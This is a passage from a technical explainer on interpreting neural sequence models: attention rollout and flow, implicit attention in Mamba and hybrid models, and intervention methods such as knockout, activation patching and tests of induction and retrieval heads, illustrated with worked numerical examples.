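For a two-layer example, let the first layer have the weights computed earlier for the three tokens. Mixing in the identity gives the rows (1, 0, 0) for "what", (0.25, 0.75, 0) for "a" and (0.122, 0.045, 0.833) for "waste". In the second layer, let "waste" attend to the three positions with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which become 0.05, 0.4 and 0.55. Three paths lead from "waste" back to the input "what", one through each position in the middle. Their total is

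$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.55 \times 0.122 = 0.217.$$

Attention flow uses the same network but treats each number as the capacity of a pipe. For each input token, it finds the largest possible flow between that token and the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow for "what" is 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.122 = 0.422.

| Input token | Second-layer weight | Rollout | Flow |
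|---|---|---|---|
| "what" | 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.422 |
| "a" | 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.445 |
| "waste" | 0.1 | 0.458 | 0.550 |

Although the second-layer weight of "waste" is only 0.1, both methods rank it first because they assume that half of each layer's output stays in place. The flows are closer together, and they don't sum to one because the method computes each separately. Flow also takes far more computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the context multiplies it by 16, whereas the computation for rollout only quadruples.

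Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the score each method gave that word. In the last layer, the rank correlation averaged 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, almost as high as rollout and flow. On a larger model that classified film reviews, the last-layer correlations with gradients were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in the same order.

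Rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information passed on. This ignores the lengths and directions of value vectors, the differences between heads, the feedforward networks and the pattern path. Rollout also assumes that half of the information at each position stays in place at every layer. That fixed half is a guess, since the heads' output may be much shorter or longer than the vector they add it to.

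Sinks make these assumptions especially misleading in large language models. Suppose that in each of 12 layers, every later position gives 46.7% of its attention to the first token, the average in Qiu and colleagues' ungated model. The share that rollout assigns to all other tokens is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.533 = 0.7665 in each layer. After 12 layers, rollout attributes 96% of the information to the first token, even if that token contributed nothing. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour early tokens in causal models, because more positions can attend to them, and recommend correcting for this, but that correction wouldn't remove the error from sinks.

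### Propagating relevance backwards

Rollout also gives the same map no matter which output is being explained. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score of one output and works backwards. At each step, it divides a unit's relevance among its inputs according to how much each contributed. If a score of 5 is the sum of 3 from one input and 2 from another, the inputs receive relevance of 3 and 2.

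*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) uses this procedure to compute relevance scores for every attention head. It combines the scores with gradients, removes negative contributions and accumulates the result across layers, which gives a separate map for each possible output. It also criticizes Abnar and Zuidema for comparing their methods only with raw attention and for not using benchmarks with relevance labels independent of the model. The lack of other comparisons is a weakness, but model-independent labels may test whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful.

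Liu and colleagues' sign test covered nine methods, including rollout, two based on relevance propagation and several based on gradients. All nine sometimes gave the most important input the wrong sign. Even the attention-times-gradient method had an error rate 14 percentage points higher on transformers than on simpler networks. The transformers tested were much smaller than current language models.

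### Dividing a language model's score among its inputs

Larger models also allow an exact decomposition if parts of the calculation are held fixed. Sun and colleagues give the equations for Llama, whose design many open language models follow. Its nonlinear steps are the softmax, the normalization of vector lengths and a product inside each feedforward network. If the attention weights, the normalizing factors and one factor of each product are held at their current values, the whole model is linear in its input embeddings. The score of any next token is then the sum of one contribution from each input token.

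These contributions have signs, account for mixing across layers and are close to zero for a sink that passes nothing on. They add up to the right total, but other divisions would too. If a feedforward network multiplies a 2 from one token by a 3 from another, the result is 6. Holding the first factor fixed credits all 6 to the second token, holding the second fixed credits all 6 to the first, and a third rule could credit 3 to each. The model's output is the same in every case, so it can't be used to choose between them.

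Holding the attention weights fixed also removes the pattern path. Suppose a text says that Anna's car is red and Ben's is blue, and then asks for the colour of Anna's car. The name in the question may matter only because it directs a head's attention to "red". The decomposition would then attribute the answer to "red" and almost none of it to the name in the question, even though changing that name to "Ben" would change the answer.

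## Weights over the past in recurrent and state-space models

An attention head keeps a key and a value vector for every earlier token. A recurrent model instead stores the past in a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every step. A state-space model is a recurrent model whose update is linear in the state. These models also have weights over the past, which we can recover by writing out the updates one after another.

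### Unrolling a recurrence

Suppose the state is half its old value plus the new input, and the output is twice the state:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad y_t = 2h_t.$$

Substituting repeatedly for the earlier state, as with Koyck's geometric lag, gives

$$y_t = 2x_t + 1x_{t-1} + 0.5x_{t-2} + \dots$$

The weights on the last three inputs are 2, 1 and 0.5.

Now let $g_t = 10h_t$ be the state. The equations become $g_t = 0.5\,g_{t-1} + 10x_t$ and $y_t = 0.2\,g_t$. The state is ten times as large, but every output is the same and the weights are still 2, 1 and 0.5.

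With several numbers in the state, the system is $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$ and $y_t = Ch_t$, and the weight on the input $k$ steps back is $CA^kB$. For any invertible matrix $T$, we can use $Th_t$ as the state instead. The matrices become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$, and the weights don't change:

$$CT^{-1}\,(TAT^{-1})^k\,TB = CA^kB.$$

For example, let two entries keep 0.5 and 0.8 of their old values, let both receive the input, and let the output be their sum. The weights are 2, 1.3 and 0.89. If the state instead holds the sum $s$ and the difference $d$ of the two entries, the same system is

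$$s_t = 0.65\,s_{t-1} - 0.15\,d_{t-1} + 2x_t, \qquad d_t = -0.15\,s_{t-1} + 0.65\,d_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = s_t.$$

Here, holding $d$ at zero would lower the third weight from 0.89 to 0.845, even though $d$ receives no input directly and doesn't appear in the output.

The coordinates of a linear system's state are therefore arbitrary, but its input-output behaviour determines the weights. In the first system, the weights 2, 1, 0.5 and so on are also its impulse response.

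### When the decay depends on the input

Mamba, an architecture introduced in 2023, computes its update anew from the input at every step. A positive number $\Delta_t$ determines both how much of the state survives and how strongly the new input enters, so a step that erases much of the past also tends to write strongly. With matrices that change from step to step, the weight of input $j$ in output $i$ is

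$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i \left( A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} \right) B_j.$$

In the first example, suppose only the decay varies, and the latest step keeps a tenth of the state instead of half. The weights on the last three inputs, from newest to oldest, become 2, 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1.

These weights hold only for this input sequence. Suppose the state keeps a tenth of its previous value whenever the new input is above 5 and half otherwise, and the last three inputs are 2, 4 and 6, with 6 the latest. The output is 2 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 13. If the latest input were 5, the output would rise to 15, because the state would keep half of its previous value and the weights would become 2, 1 and 0.5. With the original weights, the output would fall to 11. As in an attention head, an input affects both the weights and the values they multiply.

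The model's input-output function doesn't determine such weights either. We could add $x_{t-1}$ to the weight on $x_t$ and subtract $x_t$ from the weight on $x_{t-1}$. The two changes to the output, $x_{t-1}x_t$ and $-x_t x_{t-1}$, cancel for every input. This is impossible in a fixed linear system because its weights can't depend on the inputs. In Mamba, the weights are unique only for a given recurrence inside the model.

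When the decay changed, the weights on the two earlier inputs went from 1 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.1, so their ratio stayed at 2 to 1. A state with one entry has already added the two inputs, and later steps can only scale the sum. A softmax head keeps the keys separate, so every new query can set a new ratio. A state with $N$ entries holds $N$ different sums, which later outputs can combine, but having only $N$ sums still limits the possible weightings of a long past. Nguyen and colleagues point to the same limit in forecasting, where a fixed-size state may discard a rare or weak signal that becomes important much later.

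### Implicit attention matrices

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, arrange the numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ in an implicit attention matrix with one row per output and one column per input, the same layout as the heat map of an attention head. Mamba has many more of these matrices than a transformer has heads, because it runs a separate recurrence for every channel (each entry of its vectors). A small vision model they examine has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has 3 heads.

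Linear attention, which drops the softmax, also has a recurrent form. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as a memory matrix to which each token adds the product of its key and value. The query then reads the whole matrix at once. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) unrolls Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, and finds the same structure. If the state keeps a single fraction $a_k$ at each step, the weight is

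$$\alpha_{ij} = \left( a_i a_{i-1} \cdots a_{j+1} \right) \Delta_j\, (c_i \cdot b_j),$$

where $c_i$ acts as the query and $b_j$ as the key. Setting every $a_k$ and $\Delta_j$ to 1 gives linear attention. An invertible matrix and its inverse can go between $b$ and $c$ without effect, just as between keys and queries.

Unlike softmax weights, implicit weights can be negative, because a dot product can be negative, and they needn't sum to one. A row could be (3, −2, 0.1), or it could be close to zero everywhere, so the layer can output almost nothing without an attention sink. The recurrent architecture RWKV is an exception because it divides positive weights by their sum, much as a softmax does (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024, *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*).

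Plots can hide these differences. Ali and colleagues plot the absolute values of Mamba's weights and rescale them, so an input that pushes a channel down looks the same as one that pushes it up. Their version of attention rollout averages the signed weights over all channels, so a token's weights of 3 in one channel and −3 in another cancel out, although the token may affect both channels strongly.

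Without the softmax, similar keys also interfere with each other. If two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a query equal to the second key returns the second value plus 0.6 times the first. *Linear Attention Architectures* presents DeltaNet and its successors as responses to this interference. Before DeltaNet writes a new value, it subtracts the value that the memory already returns for that key. So if a later token has the same unit-length key and the update is complete, the earlier token's weight falls to zero, whereas in plain linear attention both tokens would keep their weights.

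### Masking what the matrix highlights

Ali and colleagues tested the matrices on image classifiers by masking pixels, starting with those ranked most relevant, and recording how fast accuracy fell. Lower scores are better on this test, and Mamba's averaged implicit attention scored 17.3, compared with 20.7 for ordinary attention in a transformer. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, so that higher scores were better, Mamba did worse, scoring 34.0 against the transformer's 40.8. They suspect that Mamba is more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower both of its scores. This comparison between architectures is therefore weak evidence about which kind of weight is more faithful.

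A comparison within one model avoids this problem. In a Mamba layer, a short convolution mixes each token with a few of its neighbours before the recurrence, and a gate multiplies the result afterwards. Wolf and colleagues included these steps in the matrix. On the same tests, the scores for averaged attention improved from 17.3 to 13.3 and from 34.0 to 47.7, so the original matrix had left out steps that affected which pixels mattered.

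They also measured how well the resulting maps outlined the object in an image. The full version of their gradient-based method classified 79.6% of pixels correctly. Accuracy fell to 70.0% when the method left out the convolution and to 75.1% when it left out the gate. But agreement with such outlines is stronger evidence that a map is plausible than that it is faithful to the model.

### Tests with known answers

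In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained small Mamba models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, a task in which the source of every output token is known. They compared implicit attention with the length of the vector that each token contributes to a layer's output, the measure Kobayashi and colleagues had used for transformers. They also tested *MambaLRP* (2024), which adapts relevance propagation to Mamba, and compared the methods' word alignments in translation with reference alignments. The table's translation column shows results for the smaller Mamba-1 model, translating from German to English.

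| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 (higher is better) | Copying, Mamba-2 (higher is better) | Alignment error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Length of contribution | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| *MambaLRP* | 0.22 | not available | 0.50 |

The copying scores are average precision, which is 1 if every true source ranks above all other tokens. Contributions did better than implicit attention throughout, especially in Mamba-2. In translation, contributions and implicit attention had the advantage of using their best layer, whereas *MambaLRP* combined all layers. The copying test assumes that a model that copies correctly reads from the source position or one next to it, though the state could have carried the token through other positions. Pitorro and Treviso used the original implicit attention matrices as their baseline, not the fuller ones of Wolf and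 colleagues.

Dividing a layer's output among tokens also requires choosing how to handle the nonlinear function $z\,\sigma(z)$, which Mamba applies after the convolution. If one token contributes 2 to $z$ and its neighbour contributes −1, the function returns $1 \times \sigma(1) = 0.73$. Pitorro and Treviso apply the function to each contribution separately, which gives 1.76 and −0.27, a total of 1.49. Wolf and colleagues hold the factor $\sigma(1)$ fixed and get 1.46 and −0.73, which sum to the correct 0.73. As with the products in Llama's feedforward networks, though, an exact total doesn't make this the only valid division.

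The approximation may not matter much for alignments. Pitorro and Treviso retrained a model without the nonlinear function, which made the division exact. The alignment error changed only from 0.47 to 0.46, and translation quality was almost the same.

### Inputs close to the output position

Every step between an input and the output multiplies the input's weight by another decay factor, so recent inputs tend to have larger weights. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) studied the consequences of this in video classifiers. These models scan the frames in both directions and classify the video from a special token. In the backward scan, the first frame comes just before that token.

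*READ* holds the update coefficients fixed and divides the final state of each scan exactly among the inputs. It then estimates each input's effect on the class score by assuming that later layers leave the result unchanged, so the scores are approximate. On 300 clips of 16 frames, the first frame received the highest score in 67.0% of clips under *MambaLRP* and 28.0% under *READ*, compared with the 6.2% expected if every frame were equally likely to score highest.

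A preference for the first frame isn't necessarily an error, because the classifier may depend on that frame more. In tests that removed or inserted frames, *READ* did better than *MambaLRP* on two of three datasets, but only slightly on the one these clips came from (0.144 against 0.139). *MambaLRP* was better at locating relevant regions within frames on all three. The tests therefore don't establish that the lower preference for the first frame more accurately reflects how much the classifiers depend on it.

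### Models that mix attention with recurrence

Hybrid language models combine many recurrent layers with a few softmax attention layers. This keeps most of the efficiency of a fixed-size state while allowing exact retrieval from the context. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from three hybrids, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. They conclude that retrieval depends only on attention. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a hybrid made by converting most of a transformer's attention heads into state-space heads. Removing heads one at a time showed that 11 of the 20 remaining attention heads were critical for retrieval, but only 5 of the 492 state-space heads were.

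Softmax heat maps alone may not show which part of a hybrid model determines what it retrieves. Removing a component doesn't show this either, only that retrieval needs that component. Zeng, Feng and Chen (*Who Asks, Who Answers*, 2026) gave hybrids a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, one softmax layer put 0.83 of its attention on the correct entry. They then took the output of the recurrent block just before this layer, at the final token, from a prompt about a different key and inserted it into the original prompt. The answer changed to the other key's value in 99% of cases, which shows that the recurrent block had determined which entry the softmax layer looked up.

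Removing that block reduced the attention on the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06. Accuracy stayed at 100% because later softmax layers recovered the answer, though the model's preference for the correct value over an alternative fell by about half. A heat map of the first softmax layer would suggest that the model had lost the entry. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which lacks this backup, removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13%.

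The first recurrent block's implicit attention matrix would also show weights on earlier tokens, even though this task didn't need the block to mix information across tokens. Accuracy fell to 1% without the block, but returned to 100% when Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a linear map that processed each token separately. Ordinary text did need the mixing, since the same replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

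Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used questions that require two steps. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first identify Alice as the owner and then use her name to look up the place. They copied the vector at the final token from one story into another that put Alice somewhere else, and checked whether the model answered with her location in the second story. In the four hybrids they examined closely, recurrent layers carried the name forward and an attention layer used it to look up the place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this lookup on one task, although only 4 of the 28 layers that mix information between tokens use attention.

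The recurrent layers could sometimes retrieve facts too. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer in seven hybrid models. In four of them, the odds of the new fact rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The effect is modest, but it contradicts the claim that retrieval depends only on attention, at least for these models. A softmax heat map would not show this effect, because no attention layer comes after the edited memory.

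## Testing attention heads by intervention

Researchers often describe an attention head by its role, such as copying whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. A heat map of attention weights can suggest such a role but can't establish it, because the head may pass on little information or later layers may not use its output. Researchers can test the role with an intervention, in which they change the head's attention or output while the model runs and measure how the prediction changes.

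### Planting a structure

To test the claim about copying, we can draw 50 tokens at random and then repeat the whole sequence. Random tokens follow no grammar, so only the first copy helps a model predict the second. The token at position 60 is the same as the one at position 10, so the correct next token is the one at position 11. If the claim is true, the head at position 60 should give most of its weight to position 11, whereas equal attention would give each position 1/60. The head's output should also raise the score of the token at position 11. Blocking the head's attention from position 60 to position 11 should make that token less probable.

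A head that always looks 49 positions back would also pass this test. Changing the length of the repeated sequence separates the two explanations.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout stops position $i$ from attending to position $j$. The researcher first runs the model normally and records the probability of the correct token. In a second run, the researcher sets the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity before the softmax in the chosen heads and layers, then compares the two probabilities.

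Cutting attention to a token before the softmax redistributes its weight among the other tokens, because the weights must still sum to one. In the worked example with "what", "a" and "waste", the last position had weights of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665 and an output of (1.155, −0.305). Cutting its attention to "waste" before the softmax changes the other two weights to 0.731 and 0.269 and the output to (1.462, 1.076). Setting the third weight to zero after the softmax instead gives (0.490, 0.360). The difference between the two methods is largest for an attention sink, because cutting attention to it before the softmax can multiply the head's output many times over.

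Blocking attention between two positions in only one layer can also fail to stop information from passing between them. An earlier layer may already have copied the information to a third position, or a later layer may fetch it. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) therefore blocked attention in several consecutive layers at once.

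### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another run. Take two prompts that contain the earlier text about Anna's red car and Ben's blue one. One asks for the colour of Anna's car and the other for the colour of Ben's. Let $m$ be the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue", and suppose that $m$ is 4 on Anna's prompt and −4 on Ben's. One saves a head's output at the last token of Anna's prompt, inserts it at the same place while the model processes Ben's prompt, and measures $m$ again. The usual summary is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

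$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Ben}}}{m_{\text{Anna}} - m_{\text{Ben}}}.$$

If the patch raises $m$ from −4 to 0, this share is 4/8, or one half. Patching only the attention weights, and not the value vectors, tests the pattern path separately.

The replacement value determines what the test removes. Suppose the head returns (5, 1) on Anna's prompt, (5, −1) on Ben's, and (5, 0) on average over many prompts.

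| Replacement on Anna's prompt | Vector inserted | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | (−5, −1) |
| Average over prompts | (5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Output from Ben's prompt | (5, −1) | (0, −2) |

Only the second entry distinguishes the two names. Replacing the output with zero also removes the constant 5, which later layers may use regardless of the question, so a large effect from zeroing doesn't show that the head carries the name. A head that only signals that a colour comes next would return the same vector on both prompts, so patching between them would have no effect even if the model's answer depended on that head.

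### Induction heads

An induction head is one that behaves as the copying claim predicts. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) identified such heads by measuring prefix matching on repeated random sequences. Prefix matching is the average attention weight a head puts on the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. They also checked that the head raises the score of the token it attends to.

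The mechanism needs at least two layers. A head in an earlier layer attends one position back and adds information about the previous token to each position. The key at position 11 can then encode the token at position 10 and match the query at position 60. The value vector passes on the identity of the token at position 11 itself.

Olsson and colleagues found that early in training, induction heads formed abruptly as models became better at using long contexts. They measured this ability by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Removing induction heads from small models reduced this ability substantially. For large models, most of the evidence was correlational, in that the heads and the ability appeared at the same time.

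*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) later narrowed the claim by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Across 12 language models, accuracy on tasks with a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. A head can affect accuracy on a new task much more than it affects the drop in error between two positions, or the reverse.

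### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, planted a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. They counted a token as copied by a head if the model generated the token while the head's largest attention weight was on it in the planted sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies.

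Fewer than 5% of heads qualified as retrieval heads. Removing the highest-scoring ones made models miss the planted sentence and invent answers, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. This comparison is needed because removing enough heads of any kind would damage a model. Removing retrieval heads also impaired written reasoning that refers back to the question, but did less harm when models answered from what they had learned in training.

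The score counts only literal copying, so it would miss a head that finds a relevant passage for the model to paraphrase. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead selects heads by how much attention they direct from a question to the relevant passages in realistic tasks.

### Finding a planted lag

Copying tests plant a particular earlier token for the head to find. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) instead plants a lag that the model has to infer. Each sequence has 128 tokens from an alphabet of five. The next token depends only on the token $k$ steps back, through a transition matrix $P$ shared by all sequences. The lag $k$ varies between sequences, for example among 1, 2 and 3, and the model is never given its value.

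They constructed a transformer with three attention layers that solves this task. In the first layer, each token attends to the tokens at the possible lags, and the score for a lag is the logarithm of the probability that the token there would lead to the current one. The softmax turns these scores into

$$\tilde p_{i,k} = \frac{P(s_{i-k}, s_i)}{\sum_{l} P(s_{i-l}, s_i)}.$$

If the tokens one, two and three steps back would produce the current token with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The second layer averages this evidence over the sequence. In the third layer, the weight on the token at lag $k$ from the next position is proportional to $e^{\beta \bar p_k}$, where $\bar p_k$ is the average evidence for the lag and $\beta$ determines how concentrated the weights are on the lag with the highest average. The output layer then looks up the row of $P$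 for the selected token.

The true lag should have the highest average. For two lags, D'Angelo and colleagues prove this by comparing the row $P$ for the true earlier token with the row $Q$ for the token at the wrong lag. The expected evidence for the true lag exceeds that for the wrong one by

$$\sum_j \frac{P_j (P_j - Q_j)}{P_j + Q_j} = \frac12 \sum_j \frac{(P_j - Q_j)^2}{P_j + Q_j} \ge 0.$$

With rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the expected evidence is 0.82 for the true lag and 0.18 for the other. If the rows are identical, the difference is zero and the lag can't be identified, however long the context. For three or more dependent lags, simulations support the general claim, but it remains unproved.

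The third and final layer's attention weights match the planted lag. For models trained on lags 3, 5 and 7, D'Angelo and colleagues show heat maps for a sequence with a lag of 3, in which this layer attends to the correct token. The maps for the first and third layers are nearly identical in the constructed model, a trained model of the same simplified design, and an ordinary transformer without feedforward networks. Only the third layer's weights represent the chosen lag. The 0.75 in the first layer is evidence about how one past token arose, and the second layer's weights only collect such evidence. Averaging attention over all three layers would mix these quantities.

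The third layer's weights also depend on $\beta$. If the average evidence for the three lags is 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, the largest weight is 0.43 with $\beta = 10$ and 0.96 with $\beta = 100$. A weight near one therefore doesn't mean the evidence is strong. Trained models tended to learn a large $\beta$, which suits this task because only one lag is correct.

The second layer is harder to interpret. Evidence for lag 2 at token 10 and evidence for lag 1 at token 9 both concern token 8. The construction stores evidence by the position of the earlier token, so averaging the vectors at tokens 9 and 10 would mix evidence for different lags. With three lags, it therefore uses three heads, each averaging every third token. Trained models showed similar diagonal stripes but a slightly different structure. With only one head in this layer, they predicted better than the constructed one-head model, but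 the researchers found their method difficult to interpret.

D'Angelo and colleagues found that two-layer models failed with every arrangement of heads they tried, which supports the idea that the task needs three stages. But they judged the match between trained and constructed models from heat maps and prediction errors, without cutting or replacing attention. Patching could test the mechanism directly, by inserting the second layer's output from a sequence with a lag of 1 into the model's run on a sequence with a lag of 3. The third layer should then switch to the token at lag 1.

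### Estimating planted weights

When several lags matter at once, each lag has a correct weight. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) set these weights by generating sequences from the MTD model with a shared transition matrix $\pi$. They drew new lag weights $\lambda$ for every sequence but kept $\pi$ fixed, so a model could learn $\pi$ in training but had to estimate $\lambda$ from the context.

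Their three-layer construction again starts by dividing the responsibility for each token among the lags. Let $\gamma_i(g)$ be the share for lag $g$ at position $i$ if all $m$ lags are equally likely beforehand. The second layer averages these shares, and the attention weights in the last layer are

$$\tilde\lambda_g = \frac{e^{\beta \bar\gamma(g)}}{\sum_h e^{\beta \bar\gamma(h)}}.$$

This is one step of mirror descent, an optimization method that here multiplies each weight by a positive factor and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The step starts from equal weights and moves them towards values that make the observed sequence more probable.

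With little evidence, one step comes close to the best possible estimate, the average of $\lambda$ over everything the sequence leaves plausible. Let $u_g$ be the rate at which the log-probability of the sequence rises with $\lambda_g$, starting from equal weights, and $\bar u$ the average of these rates. For small $u$, the best estimate is approximately

$$\frac1m + \frac{u_g - \bar u}{m(m+1)},$$

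and a mirror-descent step of size $1/(m+1)$ gives the same expression. With more evidence, the two diverge.

Even with unlimited context, the last layer's weights would not generally equal the planted ones. Consider an example with two states and two lags, where the state at the selected lag repeats with probability 0.9. The table gives the attention weight that the construction approaches as the sequence grows without limit, with $\beta = 30.3$ chosen so that the weight is correct when lag 1 has a planted weight of 0.8.

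| Planted weight on lag 1 | How often the last two states differ | Attention weight on lag 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10.4% | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 11.9% | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 14.7% | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 27.8% | 0.04 |

A token gives evidence about the lags only if the two states before it differ. Such positions are more than twice as common in the last row as in the second, so the same $\beta$ exaggerates the preference for lag 2. The construction ranks the lags correctly in every row, but its weights aren't reliable estimates of the planted proportions.

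The trained models' predictions are consistent with this limitation. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained models on sequences with five states and found that three-layer transformers predicted about as accurately as one step of mirror descent. This accuracy was close to optimal for short sequences but not for long ones. Five-layer models performed about as well as two steps, but this doesn't prove that they carry out two steps.

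The heat maps of trained and constructed models also match closely. The first layer's learned matrix resembles the true one. For one model, D'Angelo and Flammarion report a first row of (0.32, 0.27, 0.35, 0.00, 0.06), compared with true probabilities of (0.33, 0.21, 0.35, 0.01, 0.09). Some of the difference may not affect the model's behaviour, because adding a constant to all the scores for a given current token changes the displayed matrix but not the attention weights.

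The training set-up made the models easier to interpret. They had no feedforward networks, and training scored only the last prediction, so one $\beta$ didn't have to work for contexts of different lengths. Training also used squared error without a final softmax, because the construction already outputs probabilities. A softmax would distort them, turning (0.9, 0.1) into (0.69, 0.31). D'Angelo and Flammarion acknowledge that feedforward networks could correct this distortion but would make the calculation less transparent.

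Their main comparisons use predictions and heat maps, not a numerical score of final-layer weights against planted ones. A knockout would be a stricter test. If the final weights on lags 1, 2 and 3 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, cutting attention to lag 1 should leave weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on lags 2 and 3. The prediction should then be exactly the mixture of their rows in $\pi$ with those weights.

### Explaining where a head attends

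In the planted tasks, we know why a first-layer score is high, because it depends on a pair of tokens and the distance between them. In a language model, the vectors behind queries and keys combine many properties. Researchers can approximate such a vector as a sum of features, directions that each tend to represent something recognizable, such as "the previous word was Aunt". If feature $a$ has strength $f_a$ at the attending position and feature $b$ has strength $g_b$ at the earlier one, then

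$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; d_a W^Q (W^K)^{\top} d_b^{\top},$$

where $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the features' directions. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features to the score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this decomposition to explain attention patterns in language models, including cases of induction.

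The terms depend on the chosen features and leave out whatever those features miss, but they don't depend on how the model divides the product $W^Q (W^K)^{\top}$ between its two matrices. A large term also may not explain why the head prefers one position. If a pair of features adds 5 to every score, the softmax cancels it, while a pair that adds 2 at only one position multiplies that position's odds by 7.4. To test such an explanation, one can remove the feature from the key and check whether the attention changes as predicted.

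### Cutting links between reasoning steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, later sentences can depend on earlier ones. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) blocked all later attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how the predicted probabilities changed in each subsequent sentence. This maps which steps directly affect which others.

Suppose a model works out that $x = 4$ in step 1, repeats the result in step 2 and uses it in step 3. Blocking attention to step 1 may barely change step 3, because the model can get the 4 from step 2. The text also stays fixed during the test, so the result doesn't show what the model would have written without step 1. To measure a sentence's effect on later reasoning and the final answer, Bogdan and colleagues also had a model rewrite the sentence and continue from there many times.

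### When other heads compensate

A model may normally use a head even if removing it has only a small effect. If a head adds 3 to the score of the correct token, and other heads add 2 more than before when it is removed, the score falls by only 1.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small can compensate for the removal of attention heads. The model had to complete sentences in which John gives something to Mary, and certain heads copied the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed those heads, backup heads that had contributed little replaced much of their effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original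 effect. Therefore, no fixed correction can recover a head's normal contribution from the result of removing it.

Removing groups of heads can reveal backups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs. One can instead remove a single head while holding later components at their original outputs. This measures the head's direct effect on the prediction but leaves out any effect that passes through those components. In the example, the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1. Both values are correct, but they measure different things.

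### Replacements outside the normal range

A large effect can also be misleading, because the intervention may create a combination of internal vectors that never occurs in normal use. Many models rescale the vector at each position to a standard length before later layers use it. If a head contributes the 4 in (3, 4), removing it leaves (3, 0). After rescaling to length one, the first entry is 1 instead of 0.6, although the head added nothing to that entry. Rushing and Nanda identify this rescaling as one source of compensation, so it can make a head's measured effect either too large or too small.

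Replacing a head's output with its average keeps the part that is the same on every prompt, but the average may be unusual. If a head returns 1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the rest, it never returns its average of 0. Using the head's output from a similar prompt guarantees a realistic vector, but that vector may conflict with the rest of the calculation. In the example with two cars, the head would supply information about Ben while the other heads processed a question about Anna.

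Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the choice of replacement and outcome measure can change which components appear important. They recommend replacing words in the input with similar ones rather than adding random noise, because noise is more likely to push the model outside its normal range.

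## Attributing an output to passages of the context

Cutting or replacing an attention head tests what that head does, but someone reading a model's answer more often wants to know which passages of the context led to it. Context attribution scores each passage by its effect on the answer. Most methods estimate this effect by removing passages.

### Support and influence

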